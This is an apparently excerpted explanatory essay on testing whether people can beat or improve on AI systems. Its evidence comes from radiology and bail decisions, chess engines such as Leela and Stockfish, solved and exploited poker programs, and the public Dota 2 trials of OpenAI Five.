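| Patient history | Their estimates moved 4.0% closer to the panel's verdict |
| AI's probabilities | Their estimates moved closer to the AI's, but not measurably closer to the panel's verdict |

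The history was therefore useful, and the AI didn't have it. The second result is odd, because the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They could have improved their results by copying it, and they moved their judgements towards the AI's, but their accuracy stayed the same.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. To describe them, they used a standard equation for how people combine evidence, with probabilities expressed as odds (a 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7):

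log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its output should change the odds. Here b is the weight a person gives to that evidence and d is the weight she gives to her own. This b is different from the one in the override formula. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists' estimated weights were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own.

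The radiologists also counted some evidence twice. A radiologist and the AI use the same X-ray, so they may agree because both relied on the same shadow. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the radiologist and the AI each put the chance at 30% because of one shadow. The AI's estimate adds no new information, so she should stay at 30%. If she treats it as independent evidence and gives it full weight, she will go up to 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she will go up to about 40%, which makes her estimate worse even though she gives the AI too little weight.

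This explains why the AI's advice helped in some cases and did harm in others. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but got worse when its prediction was uncertain. These effects cancelled out in the average.

#### Could the radiologists have improved on the AI?

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate an ideal combination of the AI's and the radiologists' estimates would be. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI scored 0.85 and the ideal combination scored 0.88, so the radiologists knew something that could have improved the AI's estimates.

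The researchers also found that unassisted radiologists did better than the AI when the AI was unsure. A hospital can identify these cases in advance, so it could send them to a radiologist and leave the rest to the AI. In the researchers' calculations, the best policy usually gave a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and seldom to a radiologist who could see the AI's answer.

Neither result refutes the claim that the AI is efficient given the same information. The radiologists had the patient's history when they made the estimates used in the ideal combination, so the gain from 0.85 to 0.88 might come entirely from the history. The panel that set the correct answers had also seen the history. Because the panel consisted of radiologists, the scoring may also reward habits that radiologists share, whether or not those habits lead to the right diagnosis.

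### Testing for skill that the average hides

Even if overrides make a system's results worse on average, a tester still has to check whether people have useful information that they misuse, and whether a few people do better than the rest.

To check for misused information, the tester can ask people for their own estimates before showing them the system's, then run the regression test. If their estimates would improve the system's, people could foresee some of its errors, even if their overrides did harm. The radiologists' experiment collected suitable data, including estimates from the X-ray alone. If those estimates improved the AI's, the patient's history couldn't explain the improvement.

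The same method works on past overrides for which nobody recorded an independent estimate. As with the estate agent, the tester calculates what fraction of each change the outcomes justified, then tries making only that fraction of the change in new cases.

To check whether a minority of people override the system well, the tester should score the best performers again on new cases. Angelova and colleagues ran a similar check by splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When one judge's estimated misconduct rate relative to the algorithm was one percentage point worse than another's in the earlier half, it was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2, so the differences between judges were probably not all luck.

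Credentials are a poor way to pick people whose overrides will improve on a system. Experience did not predict which judges would do well. The only characteristic that predicted their performance was a background in law enforcement, and judges with that background did worse. Among the radiologists, 48% improved with the AI's help, but neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which ones.

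When a skilled person beats the system, the tester has to find out whether that person had more information or reasoned better. Human-computer teams in chess avoid this problem because both partners see the whole board. Elsewhere, the tester can hide the extra information from the person and see whether the advantage disappears, or give the information to the system and retrain it. In the bail court, retraining would mean building a new algorithm from everything in the judges' reports, including the details of the charge and the notes about homelessness or mental illness. If the best judges still did better on new cases, the new algorithm would be inefficient relative to them, even if the other judges did worse than the algorithm.

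## Testing whether people can find better moves: chess

Chess is a good place to test whether people can improve on a machine's choices. Both sides see the whole board, the rules fix the goal, and for some positions we know the right answer with certainty.

### Matches between people and programs

In 2005 Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, played six games against Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, and drew one and lost five. That November Ruslan Ponomariov beat the program Fritz, which was apparently the last time a person beat a top program under normal tournament conditions. A year later the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew four games against Deep Fritz and lost two, one of them by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. Kramnik had practised on a copy of the program for several weeks, though its makers updated its stored openings before the match.

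Programs have improved so much since then that ordinary games no longer show how large the gap is. Under the usual rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A gap of 800 points gives 99.0% and a gap of 1,200 gives 99.9%, so it could take hundreds of games to tell the two apart. To get a more informative score, the stronger side can give *odds*, which means starting the game without one of its pieces. The bigger the handicap it needs before the score comes back to 50%, the bigger the gap.

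### Starting a piece down

Grandmasters used to comfortably beat chess programs that gave them odds. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists four matches from 2020 to 2022 between a grandmaster and the program Komodo, which started without one of its knights. The grandmasters won all four.

The best results for a machine now come from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a free program that learned by playing against itself. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), a version of Leela that gives knight odds lost to David Navara in March 2024. The developers then switched to a neural network trained for odds games. In December the new version beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara.

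| Date | Human | Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | A few minutes | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | A few minutes | 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 4½–3½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | ½–8½ |
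| November 2025 | 17 club players and masters | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 20–14 |

Caruana was ranked second in the world at the time. Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players, also lost to Leela in blitz (games of a few minutes), by 14–2 at knight odds and 9½–4½ at rook odds. Kaufman is a grandmaster who helps run Leela's odds games, so he is well informed but not neutral.

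The developers broke a rule of good testing by changing the program partway through Benjamin's match. According to Kaufman's account, quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Benjamin scored 2½ out of 3 on the first day. The team then raised Leela's search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, and Benjamin scored 2 out of 5. Kaufman allows that this could be a coincidence, and eight games are too few to tell. Even at the higher setting, Leela used only about a second and a half per move.

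The rook-odds games give an estimate of Leela's strength without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the average rating of Leela's opponents as 2166. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 71% of the points. By the formula above, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 rating points, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321, roughly the level of a good national master.

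More time helps people a lot. At rook odds in blitz, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 against some of the world's best grandmasters, almost 600 points higher than in the long games. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in long games, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even with an extra knight. The world's best players are rated around 2800, so with hours to think they should still win when Leela starts a piece down.

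The blitz challenge of March 2026 used an even larger handicap, with Leela giving up its queen and its opponent giving up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player with a high enough rating to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters and nine International Masters (the title below grandmaster) tried the slower version of the challenge, and only Xiong won more than he lost. He lost more games than he won on his first day, and said practice against another of Leela's odds versions had helped.

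These results are strong evidence that Leela plays better than humans on average, but weak evidence about individual moves. A player with an extra rook can lose to Leela by making many small errors, even if Leela makes a few errors that the player notices. In Jerusalem, nobody won with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%.

#### Bad moves that serve the goal

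Checking Leela's odds games with an ordinary engine (a program that analyses chess positions) will turn up many moves that aren't the best on the board, but most of them aren't mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping the position tense. A program that is already losing often has to make its position slightly worse, for instance by giving up more pawns, to give its opponent chances to go wrong. So a critic who says Leela should have kept the pawns has probably mistaken its goal, which is to beat a fallible person from a lost position.

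A better candidate for a real improvement is to tell Leela's odds versions to avoid repeating moves when the opponent is known to be weak. These versions are set up as if the opponent were strong enough to score 50%, so when the opening goes badly they often allow an early draw by repetition. Weaker players accept these draws, although Leela would usually beat them if the game went on. This may be why it performed at 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem but only 2321 overall. To check the advice, a tester would have to run the changed version against similar players. If it scored better, the tester would then need to find out whether the original had the opponent's rating among its inputs.

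A player on the chess website Lichess also claims to have found a specific weakness. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how he beat the knight-odds version with an opening line about 250 years old. One win with an extra knight proves little, but if the line kept working, it would be an exploit.

### People working with engines

A more direct test of "no better choice" is to let a person use an engine and overrule it. If the person and engine together reliably beat the same engine playing alone with the same computing power, the person must be finding better moves.

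Kasparov introduced this kind of play, known as *advanced chess*, in the late 1990s. *Freestyle* tournaments followed, allowing any mixture of people and programs. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle tournament with three ordinary computers, against rivals who included grandmasters with engines. Much of their skill was in deciding which lines the engines should examine more deeply. That is a real human contribution, but they also had several engines to compare, so we can't tell from their victory how much they would have added to one engine.

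Deciding how long to let an engine run can matter as much as chess knowledge. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a game from the 2004 world championship match in which Kramnik relied on preparation that his engine had judged winning. A deeper search showed that his opponent, Peter Leko, had a winning attack, and Leko won the game.

#### Correspondence chess

Engines are now standard in correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move. Before engines were strong, the best players won many games. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a memoir of sorts by an experienced player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, and that the player himself had nine more wins than losses in a 1996 event. He recently checked his old games with modern engines and was chagrined by the result.

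Such scores have disappeared. In the 32nd world championship, which Jon Edwards won in October 2022, nobody except the player in last place won or lost more than two games. In the forum discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, one contributor checked a couple of that player's losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were even, so at least those results don't measure the quality of anyone's moves. Another contributor remembers a tournament with 54 draws and one win.

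Some players conclude that people no longer add anything. A reader commenting under ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* argues that correspondence chess is now unnecessary because the Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition between programs, does the same thing without people. The article is about a possible remedy, scoring some drawn games 3–1 instead of 2–2 when one side finishes with more material.

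But the draws don't show that human advice is useless. Both opponents have engines and can overrule them, so equally good advice on each side would cancel out. Draws also become more common as play improves. In the first official world championship match, in 1886, 75% of the games had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the long games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches (The Spectator, 2022). If a position is drawn with good play, a person can find a clearly better move and still get only a draw.

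To measure the human contribution, a tester would have to pit a person with an engine against the engine alone. If one game in fifty had a winner, it would take about 300 games to produce six decisive ones, and the person's side would have to win all six before luck became an unlikely explanation (a chance of 1 in 64 if the sides were equal). Unbalanced starting positions would produce decisive games sooner. When Zahavy's team compared versions of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught program, they used 74 openings that Sadler had chosen because they favoured one side, and reported that only about 3% of the games were draws. Each side could play every opening once as White and once as Black, so neither would benefit from the imbalance.

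### Endgames with known answers

When few pieces remain, we can judge a move by looking it up in an *endgame tablebase* instead of playing another match. A tablebase stores the result of every possible position with up to a certain number of pieces, currently seven. To build one, a computer starts from positions where the game is over and works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that a tablebase plays perfectly, whereas an ordinary engine's moves are strong but not guaranteed to be perfect.

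An engine that consults a tablebase therefore can't turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss in these endings, and no person can improve its result against perfect play. But a person might help it against an opponent who makes mistakes. A tablebase may list four moves that all keep the draw, and a grandmaster may know that three are easy to answer and the fourth sets a trap.

Without a tablebase, Leela still makes mistakes. In 2021, Haque, Wei and Müller compared its moves with tablebases for endings of three to five pieces and found errors even in a strong version that used search. *Impartial Games* (2022) traces some of its errors to trouble with *zugzwang*, in which a player would be safe if she could pass but every legal move makes her position worse, and with waiting moves, whose purpose is to hand the turn to the opponent. In these positions the result may depend on whether the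 number of spare moves is odd or even, which is hard to judge by looking at the board.

In a game against Stockfish 12, Leela blundered because it missed a forced checkmate in five moves. According to *Impartial Games*, an engine with a traditional search would usually find such a mate almost instantly. So a person who knows about this weakness can predict where to distrust Leela and use a second engine to find the better move, even though she may not be able to find it herself.

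#### How a strong program misses a move

Leela's search explains why extra time doesn't always help. Leela and AlphaZero don't examine all moves equally. They repeatedly choose the move with the highest value of

Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the search has found for the move so far, P is the probability the neural network gave the move before the search, N is the number of visits to the position, n is how many of those visits went to this move, and C sets how much the program explores. A move that looks bad at the start has a low P and a low Q, so it gets few visits, and the program may never search far enough to reach the positions where the move's advantage appears.

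*Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela searched 60 million positions in Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed endgame from the 1970s, without finding the forced win. It devoted 92.5% of them to capturing a piece and only 7.4% to the knight check that begins the solution. The network had given the capture a probability of 15.8% and the check 7.4%. If both moves had kept the same estimated value (Q), Leela's search formula would have divided the visits in roughly that ratio, about two to one. The actual ratio was more than twelve to one, so Leela neglected the check mostly because early search results made it look worse than it was.

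Anyone who knows the solution can name a better move than Leela's. But this is one puzzle, designed to be difficult, and Stockfish did better on it.

### Fortresses

People's best-known successes against engines are in *fortresses*, positions in which one side has far less material but the other side can't break through. A person can often see that the stronger side will never break through. An engine that searches move by move finds that side still far ahead after 20 moves, and after 40. Under the 50-move rule, the game is drawn only after each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which may be further ahead than the engine searches.

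The most famous example is a position from the physicist Roger Penrose, whose institute published it in 2017. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, where the bishops can't attack it. Chess engines at the time rated Black as winning easily.

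This refutes "no foreseeable error" but not "no better choice", because an engine can evaluate a position as lost for White and still move the king to the correct square. In another position that Zahavy and colleagues analyse, White has only two legal moves and both draw, so even a wrong evaluation could not lead to a bad choice.

A wrong evaluation can still cause bad moves later. In 2008, Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest engine, by blocking the position and giving up material. An engine that overvalues its extra material tends to avoid a draw it should accept, and Rybka played on for a win and lost. Nakamura foresaw this, although one fast game doesn't show how often the approach would have worked. More recently, he used similar tactics to draw against Mittens, a popular chess program.

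#### How newer engines do

Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 Penrose positions and other fortresses and checked whether each program's evaluation was close to the truth. The engines had 20 minutes per position, and AlphaZero did a comparable amount of search.

| Program | Penrose positions and fortresses solved |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32.2% |
| AlphaZero | 45.3% |
| Stockfish 15 | 56.6% |
| Crystal | 58.5% |

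Crystal is a version of Stockfish with extra code for detecting fortresses. Stockfish 15 dates from 2022, and later versions may do better. Stockfish 15's score fell to 42.3% when it had only two minutes, so more search helps with some of these positions.

The percentages don't measure how often engines misjudge ordinary positions, because people composed or collected these positions to confuse computers. Many are also variations on the same few ideas. Zahavy and colleagues write that people can solve most such puzzles, but they didn't test any people on the set.

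The researchers traced the difficulty of the positions to a lack of practice. They took a smaller version of AlphaZero that solved only 3.6% of the set and let it play against itself from those positions, without showing it the solutions. Afterwards it solved 96.2%. When they held back a random third of the positions during practice, it solved 88.2% of those, but when they held back Penrose's original position and all its variations, it solved only 11.8% of them. The program learned to solve nearly all the positions it practised, but practising one kind of fortress hardly helped it with another. A person who finds an unfamiliar kind of fortress may therefore still be able to predict the program's error, even after its makers have fixed its errors on all the known kinds.

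The team also trained a group of ten AlphaZero players with different styles. On a separate set of 200 hard puzzles, ordinary AlphaZero solved 66.0%. The group solved 77.6% when a fixed rule chose between the players' answers. At least one of the ten was right on 84.2% of the puzzles. A person who chose between the ten answers better than the rule does could therefore add at most about seven percentage points. A correspondence player faces much the same task when several engines recommend different moves.

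### How often people guess the engine's move

People can often predict an engine's move even when they can't improve on it. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who examines tournament games for signs of cheating, has found that, not counting opening moves, top grandmasters play an engine's first choice a little over half the time. Many of these moves are easy, such as recapturing a piece.

People can often predict a stronger player's next move, but not a whole game. If a grandmaster has a 55% chance of guessing each move correctly, independently of the rest, the chance of guessing forty in a row is about 1 in 24 billion.

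The useful positions for testing "no better choice" are those where the grandmaster and the engine prefer different moves. Usually the engine's move is better, and sometimes the two are equally good. The same engine is a poor judge, because it will nearly always rate its own move higher. If few enough pieces remain, a tablebase can show whether either move is better. Otherwise, the tester needs a much longer search, preferably by a different engine, or many games played from the position after each move. Fluri and colleagues found with consistency checks that even Leela can rate equivalent positions differently.

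### Who can improve on an engine

The efficiency claim is nearly true in chess for an ordinary player. She could follow an explanation of Penrose's position and see that an engine's evaluation is mistaken, but she would probably need someone else to find the position.

Grandmasters working without a computer can foresee some engine errors, especially in blocked positions, but it is much less clear how often they can name a better move than a current engine does. Most of the evidence comes from composed puzzles and old games, and Yudkowsky's judgement that engines were not yet efficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to think is about a decade old. A fair test would give grandmasters several hours with positions from recent engine games and record their suggested moves before anyone checked them.

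The claim is weakest against a specialist who also has an engine. Zahavy and colleagues describe work by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who tested Leela on fortresses. Even with a million simulations per position, its best network missed some solutions. The results improved when he considered several of its preferred moves instead of one and guided it through the stages of the position. A defender of the claim could fairly ask that Leela get the same total search without his guidance. The specialist would then have to show that his knowledge of where to search helps more than the extra computing power. In correspondence chess, such knowledge now rarely wins a game.

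## Testing for exploits in poker and video games

People played against the Go program KataGo for years before researchers found the ring attack, in which an opponent gets the program to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For some other games, we can get much stronger evidence that no exploit exists than years of ordinary play. If a game has fixed rules and is small enough, a computer can calculate the most that any opponent could win from a program, even one using a strategy nobody has thought of yet.

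### A small bluffing game

Suppose a program plays cards against one person, and each puts a chip into the pot. The person always holds a queen, while the program gets a king or a jack with equal probability. The program can bet one more chip or pass. If it passes, the higher card wins the pot. If it bets, the person can fold and lose the first chip, or call by adding a second chip, and then the higher card again wins the pot.

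The program should always bet with the king, since it wins one chip if she folds and two if she calls. With the jack, it loses one chip by passing. If it bluffs by betting with the jack, it wins one chip when she folds and loses two when she calls. Let x be the share of its jacks with which the program bluffs, and y the share of its bets that she calls. The program's average winnings per hand are

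½(y + 2x − 3xy)

If the program bluffs with a third of its jacks, the terms containing y cancel out, and it wins 1/3 of a chip per hand whatever she does. If she calls two-thirds of its bets, the terms containing x cancel out, and it can't win more than 1/3. This amount is the *value* of the game. The two strategies form an *equilibrium*, which means neither player can gain by changing theirs.

If the program bluffs with half its jacks, her best reply is to call every bet, which reduces its average winnings to 1/4 of a chip per hand. The program's exploitability is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 of a chip per hand. She still loses on average because the rules favour the program, but less than she would against perfect play. If the program never bluffs, she should fold to every bet. The program then breaks even on average, so its exploitability is 1/3 of a chip per hand.

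Exploiting an opponent is risky, but it can win more than equilibrium play. If the opponent folds to every bet, a program that detects this can bluff with every jack and win one chip per hand. A program that sticks to its equilibrium strategy would win only 1/3 of a chip per hand. Like RandBot in rock-paper-scissors, it avoids being exploited but misses a better choice.

### Cepheus

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the same calculation for a game that people really play. Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises, and it has about 3 × 10^14 decision points.

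Their program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself. At each decision, it kept a running total, called *regret*, of how much better each possible action would have done than its actual play. It then chose actions with more positive regret more often. After 68.5 days of training on a cluster of 4,800 processor cores, the researchers calculated that the best possible counter-strategy would win 0.986 mbb per hand against Cepheus. An mbb is a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand. The researchers had checked their method on small games and against independent calculations for simple strategies.

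The researchers call the game "essentially solved", meaning that a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell Cepheus from a perfect player. Imagine a woman who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. She plays about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so her average result has a standard deviation of

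5 / √61,320,000 big blinds ≈ 0.64 mbb

To have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, she needs an advantage of 1.64 times this, or about 1.05 mbb per hand. Her advantage against Cepheus is slightly smaller, so she has about a 6% chance of finishing behind. Bowling says in University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015) that such a player "cannot be certain they are actually winning". This standard is a little looser than it sounds, because almost half of such players would finish far enough ahead to pass the usual statistical test. But real people don't know the perfect counter-strategy, and they make mistakes.

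The calculation is based on the best counter-strategy, and no opponent who follows the rules can do better than that, so a tester doesn't have to choose the challengers, limit their computers or decide whether they may study a copy of Cepheus. The players still have to take turns as dealer. The dealer has an advantage of about 88 mbb per hand, so a person who dealt every hand could beat Cepheus without exploiting any flaw in its strategy.

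#### What a public trial would have shown

Bowling and colleagues also let anyone play Cepheus on a website. Over two years, people using 39,564 usernames played about 3.6 million hands and lost an average of 170 mbb per hand. To see how good players did, the researchers took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and scored them on the other half, so that lucky players would not look like strong ones. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb per hand, more than the 50 that professionals often aim to win from a weaker opponent.

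On its own, without the proof, this trial could easily have missed a player with an exploit worth twice what a professional hopes to win. The 821 usernames averaged about 2,150 hands each, and over that many hands luck alone typically shifts a player's result by more than 100 mbb per hand.

#### Strong programs with large weaknesses

Matches between programs can hide even bigger weaknesses. Bowling and colleagues calculated the exploitability of several older programs and also had Cepheus play them.

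| Program | Loss per hand to the best counter-strategy (mbb) | Loss per hand to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than the previous year's version, but it was much more exploitable.

The poker program Polaris narrowly won a match against professional players in 2008. The best counter-strategy would have won 235 mbb per hand from it, and someone who knew that strategy would have had about an even chance of a statistically convincing lead after 1,200 hands. So a program can have a large weakness that skilled people fail to exploit. The "no exploit" prediction is about what people can exploit, so high exploitability doesn't refute it, although very low exploitability confirms it.

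### Searching for a counter-strategy

In no-limit poker, players can bet any amount they have, and the two-player version has about 10^161 decision points. No computer can work through them all to find the best counter-strategy against a program. But the amount that any winning counter-strategy wins is a minimum for the program's exploitability, since the best one must win at least as much.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduces local best response, a simple method for exploiting poker programs. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the program might hold. Each time the program acts, the method looks up how often the program would take that action with each hand and updates the probabilities. On its own turn, the method calculates the average winnings from each action it could take, allowing for the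 program to fold immediately but otherwise assuming that neither side will bet again. It then takes the action with the highest average.

This method beat all four competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested. It won about 3,300 mbb per hand from Act1, which had come third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and 4,000 from Slumbot, which had come second. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand. In the competition, the margin in each match between the top three programs was less than 24 mbb per hand.

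Most of the weakness came from how the programs simplified the game to make it manageable. They grouped similar hands and played every hand in a group the same way. The local best response method based its play on the exact cards it held, so it could exploit differences between hands that the programs ignored.

These results count against the efficiency claim only for people who have a copy of the program and a computer. The method requires knowing how often the program would take an action with every possible hand, and somebody at the table can't look that up, so the results don't show that a person could have won.

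#### How the search can go wrong

A search like this can badly underestimate a weakness. For example, against a player who always calls, with 200 big blinds at stake, the best strategy is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything on the better half of one's hands. Those bets win three-quarters of the time, so the average profit is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was the favourite and sometimes lost the lead when later cards came. It won 49 when the researchers made it wait until the third round of betting.

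The difference was larger against one of the competition programs, Hyperborean 2013. The method won 619 mbb per hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round, but 5,062 when it had to wait until the third round to use them. A tester who tried only the first version might have concluded that the program was harder to exploit than a player who folds every hand.

Another program didn't group hands but considered only two bet sizes. Limited to the same two sizes, local best response lost 536 mbb per hand to it, although the best counter-strategy within those limits would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won about 2,400. So a search may fail to find an exploit only because it looked in the wrong place.

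### Libratus and the professionals

In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played no-limit poker against four leading professionals. It used a precomputed strategy for the early rounds of each hand and calculated a new strategy during play for the later rounds. The later calculations did not group hands, so they avoided the shortcut that caused most of the weakness Lisý and Bowling found.

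Libratus beat each professional individually over 20 days and 120,000 hands, winning by an overall 147 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. Brown and Sandholm report a statistical significance of 99.98% in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, treating the hands as independent.

According to Communications of the ACM, the professionals' basic strategy against Libratus was to look for weaknesses. One possible weakness was its treatment of unusual bets. In the early rounds, Libratus had prepared replies to only some bet sizes and rounded any others to a nearby one. It might treat a bet of $101 as $100, which does little harm, but larger rounding errors could cost it money.

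Each night the program selected some of the first-round bet sizes the professionals had used that day, based on how often they had used them and how far the sizes were from those it had prepared for. It calculated replies to them and added the finished ones to its strategy by morning. A bet size that exploited a real weakness on Monday might therefore stop working by Tuesday.

The match therefore showed only that four experts couldn't find and exploit weaknesses fast enough to win while the program kept fixing them. They might have beaten a frozen copy of the first day's version if they'd had months to practise the same exploit.

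The match also involved too much luck to reveal small exploits. The published significance implies that chance typically shifted the average by about 40 mbb per hand over the whole match. A professional whose strategy would win 50 mbb per hand in the long run would have needed about 200,000 hands to be reasonably sure that it won at all.

Brown and Sandholm could calculate exploitability only in smaller versions of poker. In one of them, calculating a reply to the opponent's exact bet instead of rounding the bet reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. They also warn that improving a program's results can make it easier to exploit. For example, removing rarely used actions tends to help against opponents that don't adapt, but it makes the program more predictable.

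### OpenAI Five

OpenAI let the public try to exploit OpenAI Five, a system that didn't adapt. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Players control characters called heroes and see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings.

An earlier program that played one against one had been exploitable. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes players who bought two particular items to move faster than the bot at the start, killed it early, and built on that lead. Others killed it early with a difficult series of well-aimed attacks.

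People also noticed odd habits in the five-player system. In a 2018 match described by PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, a bot stood still when an opponent blocked its path, and several human players escaped by turning invisible. The bots also placed wards, items that reveal part of the map, where they seemed useless. The humans still lost. In an online discussion opened by nadipity, a member of the team suggested that the bots dropped wards to make room for other items, so the odd ward placement may have had a purpose.

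In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG suspected that the system handled early ambushes and random behaviour badly, and picked heroes to exploit this. Their prediction about where the system would go wrong didn't help them enough to win a game.

#### The Arena

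The day after OG's defeat, Irpan (2019) wrote in *OpenAI Finals* that he fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, a simple trick that the bots would have trouble handling. Later that month, OpenAI let anyone play the system for four days.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, sometimes before play started. OpenAI Five won 4,075 of the other 4,117, or 99.0%.

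The 42 losses were to 29 teams. The first loss came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, and one team beat the system ten times. OpenAI had switched off the system's learning, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that teams repeated their most successful patterns of play and that their longest winning streak was ten games.

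Luck doesn't explain that streak. A team with a 10% chance of winning each game, far higher than the average team's, would win a given ten games in a row about once in ten billion attempts. The streak could reflect a specific weakness in the bots or very good play, and we can't tell which from the win counts. Most of the players who beat the system were highly ranked. A tester could teach the team's method to average players and see whether they started winning too.

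OpenAI's Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued every weakness and that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots, but Czarnecki's team mentions that people found exploits in OpenAI Five. Both could be true if the exploits took a lot of skill. Irpan's forecast may have been partly right, but it's hard to score because he didn't name a particular weakness.

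The trial gave most people little chance to search for exploits. Teams averaged just over two games each, and a game can last 45 minutes, so few teams could form an idea, test it and refine it. The open Leela challenge, with its 30 consecutive games, was better for this kind of search.

The Arena also used a reduced version of Dota 2. Players could use only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed items that let one player control several units. Players therefore couldn't try strategies that needed other heroes or those items.

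Even within those limits, a system that won 99.4% of its games against people still had a lot of room for improvement. Berner and colleagues later trained a second version from scratch, and it won more than 98% of its games against the one that had played in the Arena. This doesn't show an exploit, because the second version may just have been better in general.

#### AlphaStar

DeepMind's program AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies. OpenAI (2019) notes that AlphaStar had beaten good professionals in private but lost its live match to one. OpenAI Five had a similar record before it beat OG. One lost match is not enough to show that a program can be exploited.

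To prepare for unfamiliar opponents, OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions. According to Berner and colleagues, AlphaStar instead trained in a league of many programs, some of which learned to beat particular others. This league searched for counter-strategies, so it could reveal a weakness before any human opponent did. But it could find only the kinds of strategy that its members learned to play.

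### Choosing a method

A proof is the best evidence against exploits, but it applies only to the rules the computer analysed. The result for Cepheus holds only for two-player games. If a third player joined, the program's two opponents could secretly cooperate against it. Requiring a proof can also be too strict when the question is whether people can exploit a program, as Polaris shows.

When a game is too large for a proof, a computer search can show that a weakness exists and give a rough lower bound on its size. People may not be able to use the weakness themselves. Pelrine could learn the attack on KataGo, but nobody could update 1,326 probabilities in their head during a hand of poker. A person might still learn a simpler rule by watching the computer play, such as which bet sizes its opponent handles badly.

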